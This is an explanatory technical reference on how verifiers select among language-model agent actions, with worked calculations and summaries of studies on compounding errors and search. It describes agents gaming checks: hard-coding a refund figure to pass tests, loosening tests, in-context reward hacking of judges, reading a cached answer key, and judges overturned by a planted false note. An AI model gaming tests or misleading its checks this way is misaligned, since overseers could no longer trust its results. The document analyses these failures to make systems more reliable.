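Selection can also happen at intervals between a single step and a whole run, and researchers have tested this on ordinary text. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe blockwise best-of-K. The generator writes K continuations of M tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). A scorer, trained to predict the reward of the finished answer, picks one, and the generator carries on from there. If a block is as long as the answer, this is ordinary best-of-K. Shorter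 blocks mean more selections, and the KL bound is the bound for one selection times the number of blocks.

In Mudgal and colleagues' first test, longer answers earned a higher reward, so the true value was certain. Blockwise selection with K = 6 reached about the same length and the same KL as ordinary best-of-50. The KL bound is 0.96 nats for a choice among 6 and 2.93 for a choice among 50, so about three choices among 6 apply as much selection pressure as one choice among 50 but require generating far less text. This worked with only one of the two scorers they trained. The other predicted length much less precisely, and they suspect this is why it did poorly at choosing between blocks.

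The results were less favourable when the reward stood for human preferences. On both helpful and harmless conversation and summaries, blockwise selection clearly improved on the generator but did not match ordinary best-of-K at equal KL. In tests with blocks of up to 32 tokens, smaller blocks generally gave worse results at equal KL. One likely reason is that the blockwise scorers were weaker verifiers. On pairs of complete answers, they picked the one that people preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used in ordinary best-of-K.

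*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a higher worst-case reward, across several objectives, for blockwise selection with 16-token blocks and K = 4 than for best-of-16 over whole answers of up to 256 tokens. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but the comparison is roughly by number of candidates and lets the KL vary. Sixteen blocks with K = 4 can reach 10 nats, while best-of-16 can't exceed 1.84. Together, the two papers suggest that blockwise selection gains more reward per candidate but less per nat. The second paper also measures the same reward used for selection, so its result is weak evidence about exploits.

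### When every step has to be right

In some tasks a single wrong step ruins the result, so we multiply the steps' probabilities of being right instead of adding up their quality. As a made-up example, suppose a task takes 20 steps and each candidate step has a 70% chance of being right. The verifier accepts every right candidate and 20% of the wrong ones, and at each step the agent samples candidates until the verifier accepts one.

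```
accepted steps that are right   =  0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 · 0.20)  =  92%
20 right steps, no verifier     =  0.70^20                      =  0.08%
20 right steps, with verifier   =  0.92^20                      =  19%
```

The agent succeeds about 240 times as often with the verifier as without it, even though the verifier lets through one wrong candidate in five and its errors compound over the run. The generator's errors also compound, and they are more frequent than the verifier's.

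Whole-run selection could reach the same 19%. The company would let the generator complete whole runs and discard each one in which the verifier rejects any step. About one run in 242 would survive, so this would take about 4,800 actions on average, compared with 26 when checking at every step. The surviving runs have the same distribution either way, so the selection pressure is also the same. Beirami and colleagues show that sampling until something passes has a KL divergence of ln(1/w), where w is the chance that a sample passes. Here w is 0.76 per step, which gives 0.27 nats per step and 5.5 nats for the run.

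The verifier adds the most percentage points on 5-step tasks, where it raises the success rate from 17% to 66%. On 50-step tasks, the agent succeeds only 1.6% of the time even with the verifier. To complete half of all 20-step tasks, the agent would need a verifier that accepts no more than 8% of wrong candidates, and for 50-step tasks the limit is 3%. The tolerable error rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the task.

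A verifier can also reject correct work. If the agent just samples again, this mostly costs time, but if it tries to repair the rejected step, it may break something that was right. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, includes this in a formula for the reliability of a checked step:

```
p′  =  p · (1 − f·b)  +  (1 − p) · c · r
```

A step is correct with probability p before the verifier checks it. The verifier catches a share c of wrong steps, and the agent repairs a share r of those. The verifier also wrongly flags a share f of correct steps, and the agent breaks a share b of those. Checking helps only if (1 − p)·c·r is larger than p·f·b.

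Dastidar estimated these quantities in a commercial system that the company Leni built for business tasks. On spreadsheet tasks, the verifier caught about 20% of errors and the system repaired about 75% of those, with no observed damage from false alarms. If the same rates held for every step of a ten-step chain with p = 0.95, success would rise from 60% to 65%. If the verifier also raised false alarms on 10% of correct steps, and half of the resulting repairs did damage, success would fall to 39%. A mostly correct agent is especially vulnerable to false alarms because the verifier checks far more correct steps than wrong ones.

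The measured rates come from a vendor's test of its own product and describe whole tasks, so the step-by-step figures are only an illustration. Dastidar's model also implies that checks matter most in long chains, but the paper's data do not cleanly test this prediction. In the strict example above, the prediction holds for the ratio between the two success rates, which keeps growing as chains get longer, but not for the difference between them. Real agents also repair many of their own mistakes, so in most tasks mistakes do less damage than either calculation assumes.

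### Several exploits in the same run

The chain example treats all errors alike. For exploits, the important number is how many end up in the run the company uses. Suppose again that each candidate independently has a 0.1% chance of being an exploit, and that an exploit always outscores honest work.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can't select anything the generator never writes. In the web shop example, each method draws 800 actions and so generates at least one exploit in 55% of cases. With step-level selection, the agent carries out every exploit it finds, unless two turn up at the same step. With whole-run selection, the 800 actions belong to 16 separate runs, and the company uses only one of those runs.

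The table gives the chance that the final run contains a given number of exploits. The figures for whole-run selection are for the worst possible verifier, which always picks the run with the most exploits.

| Exploits in the final run | Generator alone | Whole-run selection, at most | Step-level selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 4.9% | 55% | 55% |
| At least 2 | 0.12% | 1.9% | 19% |
| At least 3 | 0.002% | 0.03% | 4.5% |

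In the worst case, the two methods are equally likely to deliver a run with at least one exploit, but step-level selection is more likely to deliver a run with several. The generator produces a run with three exploits once in 53,000 attempts, and whole-run selection can find such a run only if one of its 16 attempts contains all three. Step-level selection can combine exploits that appeared separately, each among a different set of 16 candidates. When exploits are very rare, it makes a run with k of them about n^(k−1) times as likely as whole-run selection does at worst. With n = 16, that is a factor of 16 for two exploits and 256 for three. The factors in the table are smaller, about 10 and 150, because exploits there are not rare enough for the approximation to be accurate.

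If every exploit does the same damage, the average damage per run is not very different under the two methods, since a run contains 0.79 exploits on average with step-level selection and at most 0.57 with whole-run selection. The difference is greater if the company has several safeguards. A hard-coded refund might still fail a second test or look odd to a reviewer, but if other edits in the same run have weakened that test and hidden the odd behaviour, the mistake may reach customers.

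The calculation also assumes that exploits are spread evenly over all tasks, which is probably false because some codebases have worse tests than others. If instead 1% of candidates are exploits in one task out of ten and none are in the rest, the overall average is still 0.1%. Step-level selection then delivers a run with at least three exploits in 9.9% of all tasks, and whole-run selection does so in at most 2.0%. Clustering makes such runs more common under both methods, but it reduces the ratio between their rates from about 150 to 5, because a single run on a badly tested codebase can easily contain several exploits even without selection.

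## How a wrongly chosen action affects later steps

The calculations so far treated the steps as independent. In a real run of the web shop agent, when step 13 starts, the code contains the fixed refund figure from step 12 and the record contains that edit. The mistake can affect later steps through the code and through what the generator and verifier read. It can also lead the run into situations that nobody has tested the verifier on.

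### The changed codebase

Suppose the agent loosens a test at step 20 to accept any refund within five euros of the correct amount. The tests now pass more wrong edits at each of the remaining 30 steps. If 30% of candidate edits are right and the tests pass 10% of the wrong ones, a passing edit is right 81% of the time, by the earlier formula for pass-or-fail tests. If the loosened test raises that 10% to 40%, a passing edit is right only 52% of the time, even though the generator is as good as before.

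Worse, the fixed refund figure can later cause the verifier to rank a wrong edit above a correct one. If the agent adds a loyalty discount, an edit that calculates the new refund correctly may fail because it calls a function that returns the same figure for every order. An edit that hard-codes a second figure passes.

How easily the damage from a wrong action can be repaired is an empirical question. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a probe that cuts a finished run short at successive points, applies the known correct solution from there, and checks the result. The recoverable share was 7.6% for a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified and 87.4% for telecom tasks in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The coding figure is uncertain because two ways of interpreting the repair gave very different answers. But two domains within τ²-bench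 also differed clearly, so the recovery rate for one kind of work is probably a poor guide to the rate for another.

An evaluator can largely prevent loosened tests from affecting later checks by keeping its own tests out of the agent's reach. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own code, each milestone has its own tests, which run in a separate container on a copy of the agent's workspace. Most of them also re-test earlier behaviour. Loosening a test in the workspace therefore doesn't help the agent pass the benchmark's tests. A verifier that compares edits in a live project often has only the project's own tests to rely on.

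### What the generator reads

Language models tend to continue the patterns in their input, and the generator's input includes the record of the run. If the record contains several hard-coded values, the generator may propose more of them. If this raised the share of exploits among candidates from 0.1% to 1%, best-of-16 would select an exploit at 15% of steps instead of 1.6%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how a model's past errors affect its later ones. In their deliberately easy task, the model had a dictionary that gave each word a number, and at every turn it looked up a word and added its number to a running total. Accuracy fell as the turns went by. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models did worse when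 more of the inserted answers were wrong. The length of the history can't explain this, because it was the same in every case. The wrong totals can't explain it either, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Larger models had the same problem. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they got worse as the share of errors rose. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many current agents use reasoning models, so the simplest form of this problem may be disappearing.

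Reasoning gave less protection in a richer task. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), models ran a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximize profit, while messages in the simulation pressed them to cut emissions instead. Working alone, every model except GPT-4o-mini kept to its instructions for 30 steps. The other models then took over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently, but only GPT-5.1 also did so in the study's hardest version.

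In that version, where the goal changed partway through, most models invested new money correctly but did not sell the wrong stocks they already held. A coding agent that behaved like this would stop adding hard-coded figures but leave the one from step 12 in place. However, the drifted history came from a weaker model, and the new model inherited a portfolio along with it, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the history from the effect of the portfolio.

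Shortening an agent's history is not a safe remedy. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced the effect in models without reasoning, but their task needed little from those turns except the latest total. *DeLoop* (2026) examines loops, in which an agent repeats an earlier action and gets the same result. Qwen3-8B looped at least once in 29.0% of coding tasks with its full history, and in 57.3% with a summary. A model is probably more likely to repeat a failed attempt that is no longer in its context.

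If the agent keeps a memory between tasks, a mistake can also affect later tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which an agent draws a faulty lesson from one task, acts on it in another, and then draws the same lesson from the record of the second task, so deleting the original lesson would not end the cycle. The evidence that errors recur this way is only a correlation between earlier and later lessons. With Llama 4 Scout on household tasks in a text simulation, agents that stored both records and lessons succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 55% for agents that stored only records and wrote new guidance for each task where needed.

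### What the verifier reads

If the record states that step 12 fixed the refund bug, a language-model judge may accept that and score later edits accordingly.

In an early experiment, Pan, He and colleagues (2024, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*) had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge of college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the draft and commented on it, and the author then revised it. Each round produced only one draft, so there was no selection among candidates. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who found that quality fell in the last round. Another copy of the judge, which saw each essay without its history, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the history rather than from a general inability to judge essays.

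Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. The gap between the judge's scores and human scores was clear when both saw the same number of rounds, and not statistically significant when one saw more than the other. They suspect that a model given the same context in both roles makes the same misjudgment in each. The effect was weaker in GPT-4. The study used 23 essays and models from 2023, so it mainly suggests a mechanism to look for in newer systems.

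In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) looked for a related mechanism in ten more recent models. A model wrote a patch for a SWE-bench issue and then rated how likely it was to be correct. Patches that passed the tests were rated higher than patches that failed in about 99% of comparisons when the patch appeared in a new conversation as material from the user. This fell to 92% when the patch appeared as the model's own previous turn, and to 89% when the model rated the patch in the same response that contained it. A failing patch was therefore rated higher about eight times as often in the previous-turn format as in a new conversation.

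Simply telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect, and larger reasoning budgets did not consistently help. The bias raised the ratings of wrong patches more than those of right ones, so it can change which of 16 edits the agent selects. A harness that uses the same model to generate and verify edits can avoid the worst of this bias by scoring them in a fresh conversation.

A judge can be misled even when it has tools to check the facts. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) let judges run code, query databases and inspect files after an agent had finished. They then added one sentence to the judge's instructions, a false claim that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case the judge confirmed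 that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly, and still failed the run. In two thirds to three quarters of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges similarly reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

A note in the middle of the agent's record, where the agent's own claims would appear, had about half the effect. False claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success on most tasks, but the reverse was true on SWE-bench Verified, which is more worrying for a coding agent. The planted verdicts were attributed to an outside authority, and notes that named a less credible source influenced the judges less. An agent's own remark that the bug is fixed may therefore have a smaller effect.

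*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that a score from a previous round also influences a judge's next score, even though the answer under review is unchanged. The condition with the earlier score also included an attempt number, so the earlier score may not be the only cause.

### Scores that return to the generator

The loop at the start of this reference records each chosen action and its result, but not its score. Many agents do receive something close to a score, even if it is only test output. The generator can then adapt to the verifier even when nothing selects among candidates. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking because it happens within the model's context, without further training.

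According to Pan and colleagues, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024) had a model repeatedly rewrite tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. The toxicity was a side effect on a goal other than engagement, whereas in the essay experiment the judge and the human readers increasingly disagreed even though they applied the same criteria.

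Similar gaps appear in code. In a study appended to *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues had agents optimize programs over repeated rounds, using measured results as feedback. On KernelBench, a set of programs for graphics processors, 73.8% of optimizations improved the measured score without improving performance on the real task. The share was 46.8% on the algorithm problems of ALE-Bench. These figures show how often the gap occurred but not what caused it, since an agent might have found an exploit in the first round and kept it.

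*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which the adaptation was visible. A program that rewrites prompts to improve a judge's score eventually wrapped every answer's rationale in stock phrases full of terms the judge rewarded. The change broke no rules and added no content, but the scores rose. In early runs without a sandbox, agents could also access cached results from earlier evaluations, and some read the answer key.

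### Situations outside the verifier's tests

A verifier's measured error rate applies to situations like those it was tested on. By step 40, the web shop's code may contain a hard-coded refund amount, two functions that work around it and a test that no longer checks anything. Few of the verifier's training examples will look like that, so it may be wrong much more often than its test results suggest. Each wrong choice can then make the code even less like the training examples.

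The evidence that a wrong action makes the verifier less accurate at later steps is indirect. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* agreed with human labels in 80% of cases on the 15 directories used to tune it, but in 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. This shows that judges can lose accuracy on unfamiliar material, but here that material came from the evaluators, not from an agent's earlier mistakes. Gui and colleagues' finding that Eurus helped with one generator's programs and hurt with another's has the same limitation. A direct test would compare the verifier's accuracy late in runs with and without step-level selection. The closed-loop robot experiments in a later section come closer to such a test.

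Researchers have measured how the generator and the verifier use the history in controlled experiments that changed only the history. The effect of a weakened test on later scores follows from how tests work, but how often it occurs in searching agents is unknown. The claim that agents drift into untested situations is still supported mostly by argument. None of the experiments in this section chose among several candidates at every step, so they show that mistakes can persist, but not how strongly persistence and selection reinforce each other.

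### A model with two states

A simple model shows how much persistence matters. At any time the run is either normal or exploited, where "exploited" means that an earlier exploit still affects the code or the scores. A normal run becomes exploited with probability e at each step, and an exploited run returns to normal with probability r, the recovery rate. If P is the chance that the run is exploited now, then

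```
P after the next step     =  P · (1 − r)  +  (1 − P) · e
share of time, long run   =  e / (e + r)
```

With best-of-16 and one exploit per thousand candidates, e is 1.6%, as calculated earlier. The table gives the average number of steps that end with the run in the exploited state, for runs of different lengths.

| Recovery rate | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
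| 0 | 4.6 | 16 | 51 | 141 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 13 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The chance that a 50-step run contains at least one exploit is 55% in every row. Without recovery, the run also ends in the exploited state 55% of the time, compared with 14% at a recovery rate of 0.1 and 3% at 0.5. This is probably the most important difference for the company, which uses the final code.

A modest recovery rate can shorten the exploited part of a run more than a large cut in the number of candidates. Choosing among 8 candidates instead of 16 halves e and, without recovery, reduces the exploited part of a 50-step run from 16 steps to 9. With all 16 candidates, raising the recovery rate from 0 to 0.1 reduces the exploited part to 5.8 steps and keeps the full benefit of the extra candidates.

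The model so far leaves out the possibility that an exploit can make further exploits more likely while its effects persist. Suppose the chance of selecting another exploit rises from 1.6% to 10% per step while the run is exploited. A 50-step run without recovery then contains about 2.1 exploits on average, compared with 0.8 if the steps were independent. With a recovery rate of 0.5, the average is about 0.9, because the run rarely stays exploited long enough for a second exploit to occur.

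A constant recovery rate is the model's least realistic assumption. A fixed refund figure is easy to remove at step 13 but much harder to remove at step 40, when other functions depend on it. Agents may almost never recover from some states. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes results from Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for a very long time. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. These meltdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's context was.

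### Errors that grow with the square of the run's length

In the top row of the table, doubling a run from 25 to 50 steps multiplies the exploited steps by 3.5. A longer run has more opportunities for a mistake, and an early mistake has more steps left to affect. When e·T is small, the number of exploited steps is close to e·T²/2. With recovery, each exploit lasts about 1/r steps on average, and the total approaches T·e/(e + r), which grows in proportion to T.

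The same two growth rates appear in the theory of imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver. Its training covers only the situations the expert gets into. Once the system drives by itself, a small mistake can put it somewhere the expert never went, where it is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these errors compound, giving an error bound that grows with the square of the task's length.

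Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out both cases. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the learner's error rate:

```
ε measured in the expert's situations:      extra cost  ≤  T² · ε
ε measured in the learner's situations:     extra cost  ≤  u · T · ε
```

Here u is the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With ε at 1.6% and T at 50, the quadratic bound is 40, far above the 16 exploited steps in the two-state model, because it covers the worst case. Its growth rate is still correct for some tasks. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a system predicts a sequence from its own previous outputs. The exact formula for this example gives about 13 mistakes in 50 steps, compared with 0.8 if the system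 always saw the correct previous output. The formula is the same as the two-state model's with r equal to e, meaning that the system recovers only as often as it goes wrong.

The proof of the linear bound compares a series of runs. In each run, the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest, with t increasing by one from run to run. Two consecutive runs therefore differ only in who takes one action. Averaged over the T steps, the probability that the learner and expert disagree on that action is at most ε, and a disagreement adds at most u to the total loss. Adding up the T differences gives the bound u·T·ε.

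If the expert can get back on track within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound is linear. If a mistake can't be undone, u may be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. For the web shop, a competent engineer who took over at step 13 could remove the fixed figure in an edit or two, so u is small. If the agent had already sent wrong refunds to thousands of customers, the engineer could not undo that, and u would be large.

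The comparison with a verifier is only an analogy, since a searching agent doesn't have to copy anyone, but it suggests how to test a verifier. An error rate measured on runs by the generator alone is like one measured in the expert's situations, and it doesn't rule out quadratic growth. To rule that out, a team has to measure the verifier's errors on the runs that its own selections produce, and mistakes in those runs have to be repairable. Ross and colleagues solve the corresponding problem in training by letting the learner act and asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches.

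*Verify to Amplify* (2026) distinguishes two mistakes a verifier can make when it checks a chain of reasoning step by step. Rejecting a correct partial solution may only lead to an unnecessary "I don't know", while accepting a faulty one may lead to a wrong answer. An agent that always carries out the top-scoring candidate cannot abstain, so if its verifier scores the right edit below a worse one, the agent carries out a worse edit.

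### When feedback from the environment helps

The linear bound requires that mistakes can be repaired, but the agent also has to repair them. Crashes, compiler errors and failed tests give it some help beyond the verifier. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Visible error signals appeared at similar rates in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Failed runs may have involved harder tasks, which could explain part of the difference.

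Exploits are probably harder to recover from than ordinary errors. An ordinary bug usually makes something fail, but the agent chose the fixed refund figure because it passes the check. The error stays hidden until someone tries an order with a different price. High recovery rates for ordinary bugs are therefore a poor guide to r for exploits.

Sometimes the feedback comes from the verifier. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) examines a system that transcribes tables and uses a language-model judge to improve its attempts. In an audit of 48 pieces of feedback, 12 identified real errors and 28 conflicted with the reference transcription. The audit drew on four separate groups of cases, so these numbers are not an overall error rate. The judge's scores were also unstable. It scored eight attempts at each of 39 tables three times,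 and the same attempts scored highest every time for only 16 tables.

Even a clear signal from the environment may not lead to a repair, because the verifier still has to choose the repair at the next selection. Suppose that a crash at step 30 reveals the fixed refund figure, and that each candidate edit has a 5% chance of being a proper repair. If the verifier treats repairs like any other edit, the agent repairs the code 5% of the time. If it always ranks repairs highest, the agent repairs the code 56% of the time, which is how often at least one of the 16 candidates is a repair. If it always ranks them lowest, the agent almost never repairs the code, because all 16 candidates would have to be repairs.

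With e at 1.6% and such a signal available at every step, a 50-step run spends 1.4 steps in the exploited state if the verifier favours repairs, 8.8 if it is neutral towards them and 16 if it ranks them last. More candidates widen the gap between a good and a bad verifier, because they help the agent find a repair but also give the verifier more alternatives to rank above it. A repair that takes two edits is especially likely to be ranked below the alternatives, because removing the fixed figure makes a passing test fail, and the test passes again only after the second edit corrects the formula. Rollback, which a later section discusses, can avoid this ranking if something other than the verifier triggers it.

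## Beam and tree search: looking several steps ahead

The agent passes over the two-edit repair in the web shop because the verifier scores it after only the first edit. If the agent compared pairs of edits, the verifier could score the finished repair, which is the main attraction of deeper search. The agent explores several possible sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the best one, and searches again from the result.

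An agent can look several steps ahead only if it has somewhere to try actions out, such as a simulator or a sandbox it can copy. Much of the research therefore uses written mathematics, where a step is a line or paragraph of reasoning that can be discarded without consequences.

### Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search extends several partial solutions in parallel and keeps the best b of them after every step:

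```
beam ← the b best of K sampled first steps
repeat
    candidates ← extend each partial solution in the beam K/b times
    score every candidate with the verifier
    beam ← the b candidates with the highest scores
until every solution in the beam is complete
```

With b = 1, beam search is the same as the web shop agent's step-level selection. With a larger b, it keeps a partial solution with a mediocre score as long as fewer than b others score higher. The verifier is usually a process reward model, which scores individual steps of a solution and not just the final answer.

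Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of possible continuations by repeating four operations:

- Select: start at the root and follow promising branches down to the edge of the tree.
- Expand: sample one or more new continuations there.
- Evaluate: let the generator finish the solution and score the result, or have the verifier score the unfinished one.
- Back up: add the score to the running average of every branch on the path back to the root.

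The most common version, UCT, selects the branch with the highest value of

```
average score  +  c · √( ln N / n )
```

where N counts visits to the parent and n counts visits to the branch. The second term is large for branches the search has rarely visited, and the constant c determines how much it explores. Chang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Step-level Verifier-guided Hybrid Test-Time Scaling for Large Language Models*, use a related rule and replace the finished solutions with scores from a process reward model. This saves a lot of computation, but the search then depends on the verifier's opinion of unfinished work.

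### How repeated maxima inflate a value

Suppose the web shop agent looks three edits ahead and considers two options each time, which gives eight paths. Every path has a true value of 0.60, and the verifier's errors have a standard deviation of 0.08. The search gives each branch the value of its best continuation:

```
eight paths          0.52 0.61   0.58 0.71   0.49 0.64   0.67 0.58    average 0.60
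best of each pair      0.61        0.71        0.64        0.67       average 0.66
best of each four            0.71                    0.67             average 0.69
root                                     0.71
```

The scores at the bottom of the tree are right on average, but the values rise at every level because taking the maximum tends to select scores that are too high, which is the optimizer's curse again. Taking maxima level by level gives the same result as taking one maximum over all the paths, so a search three edits deep with 16 options per edit is a choice among 4,096 paths. If every path is worth 0.60, the value at the root averages about 0.89, compared with 0.74 for a search one edit deep.

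The inflation is larger in branches with more options or noisier scores, so it can change which branch the agent picks. Suppose one edit leaves a single sensible next edit and leads to a true value of 0.65, while another leaves 16 possible next edits, all leading to 0.60. If the verifier scores the two edits directly, the agent picks the better one about two thirds of the time. If it looks one edit further and takes the best score in each branch, the worse branch's best score averages 0.74, and the agent picks that branch more than four times in five.

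The example assumes that the verifier is equally accurate at both depths. In practice it may be more accurate on later states, because more of the work is finished, and this is the main reason looking ahead can still help.

Monte Carlo tree search backs up averages, which are less exposed to this effect. However, the search visits high-scoring branches more often, so those branches get more weight and the averages move towards the maxima.

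### Overestimation in Q-learning

The inflation is worse when new errors enter at every level, as in Q-learning, a training method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. It moves each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, which it picks by taking the highest of its own noisy estimates. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes how an overestimate then raises the estimates for the situations that lead to it. Underestimates spread less, according to *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021), because taking the maximum tends to exclude them.

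Thrun and Schwartz analysed the problem in 1993. If the errors are uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, there are m actions and the discount factor is γ, then, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports their result,

```
overestimate added by one update  ≤  γ · ε · (m − 1)/(m + 1)
```

The bound is reached when all actions are equally good. With 16 actions, errors of at most 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, one update adds less than 0.009 to the overestimate. But if every step back from the end of a task introduces new errors of this kind, the estimate 50 steps back is about 0.35 too high.

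Thrun and Schwartz also showed when these overestimates keep Q-learning from finding the best policy. As *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the result, this happens if Q-learning overestimates values by γc and the discount factor γ is greater than 1/(1 + c). For example, if a situation is worth 1, the situation one step earlier should be worth γ, but it appears to be worth γ(1 + c). When γ is above the threshold, the apparent value exceeds 1, so moving away from the goal looks like progress. With c = 0.02, the threshold is about 0.98.

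Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, dates from 2010 and uses one set of estimates to choose the best action and another to value it. If their errors are independent, the second estimate doesn't tend to be too high for the action that the first one chose. In the small tree above, a second verifier would on average give a score of 0.60 to the path that scored 0.71. The method can slightly underestimate values, and it helps less when the two estimates share errors, as two verifiers trained on the same data probably would.

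### When deeper search gives worse decisions

Game programs usually play better when they look further ahead. But in the 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl studied artificial board games in which deeper search led to worse moves, an effect known as lookahead pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews this work and extends it to newer search methods.

Looking further ahead can make an agent more vulnerable to verifier errors. Suppose an edit leads to a dead end, and a pass-or-fail verifier mistakes a dead end for a promising state 5% of the time. If the verifier judges the edit directly, the agent is misled 5% of the time. If the agent looks one edit further and counts the branch as promising when any of its 16 continuations looks promising, it is misled 56% of the time if the errors are independent. Looking two edits further gives 256 continuations,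 and the agent is misled almost every time. The dead end then looks as good as a branch that leads to a repair. If the verifier makes the same error on all continuations of a branch, the agent is misled 5% of the time at every depth.

Nau and colleagues brought the competing explanations together in 2010. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary, pathology was most pronounced when there were many possible moves, when nearby positions often differed in true value, and when the evaluation used only a few distinct scores. It was not widespread in real games, although it did occur in some parts of chess and some variants of the board game Kalah. In other artificial games, correlation between the values of neighbouring positions was enough to remove it.

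Nguyen and Ramanujan tested UCT on artificial two-player games where they could set the "critical rate", the chance that a move other than the designated best one turns a won position into a lost one. They generated 500 games for each setting and ran the search for up to 100,000 iterations. At a critical rate of 1, where every such move loses, more search produced worse decisions at every setting they tried. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many possible moves and a lot of exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

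They also prove that with enough exploration, averaging can cause this even if every evaluation is perfect. With two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, a right and a wrong move lead to positions with opposite outcomes, but the shares of won positions further down the two branches become more alike. The difference halves at each level and is only about 3 percentage points after five levels. A search that explores evenly averages mostly over these deep positions, so it can no longer distinguish the right move from the wrong one.

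These games have an opponent and a coding agent usually doesn't, so the results don't transfer directly. UCT also showed few signs of pathology in the original artificial games of the 1980s. The conditions for pathology are still worth checking in a coding agent, because a step can have many options, a small edit can decide whether the program works, and unit tests give few distinct scores.

### Guided search and repeated sampling

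*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes complete solutions without guidance. The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, trained on either GSM8K (grade-school problems) or MATH (competition problems). The verifiers were an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution ends in the right answer, and a process reward model, which predicts whether a step is correct.

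Each method produced between 1 and 32 finished solutions per problem, and beam search used eight candidates per surviving solution at every step. The measure was coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution, averaged over three repetitions.

With a single finished solution, guided search was better on both benchmarks. On GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points at one solution, but repeated sampling was ahead at 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, search guided by the outcome value model fell behind repeated sampling at 4 solutions. At 32, it was about 20 points behind, and search guided by the process reward model was nearly 30 points behind.

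The loss was larger on harder problems and on problems unlike those in training. The table shows, in percentage points, the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath on MATH. In the last column, neither the generator nor the verifier had trained on problems of the hardest level.

| Verifier | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, not in training |
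|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. They then looked at the problems that beam search, with a beam of 8, 64 candidates and the outcome value model, had failed to solve. Between 77% and 89% of these failures were selection failures, in which valid candidates existed but the search dropped them all. In the rest, the generator had produced no valid candidate at some step.

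The search fails when the verifier ranks invalid candidates above valid ones and no valid candidate reaches the top eight, so the beam prunes every valid path. Sampling more candidates doesn't solve this. At the first step, the share of problems with at least one valid candidate kept growing up to 256 candidates, but the share for which the verifier kept a valid one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Failures were most common where few candidates were valid.

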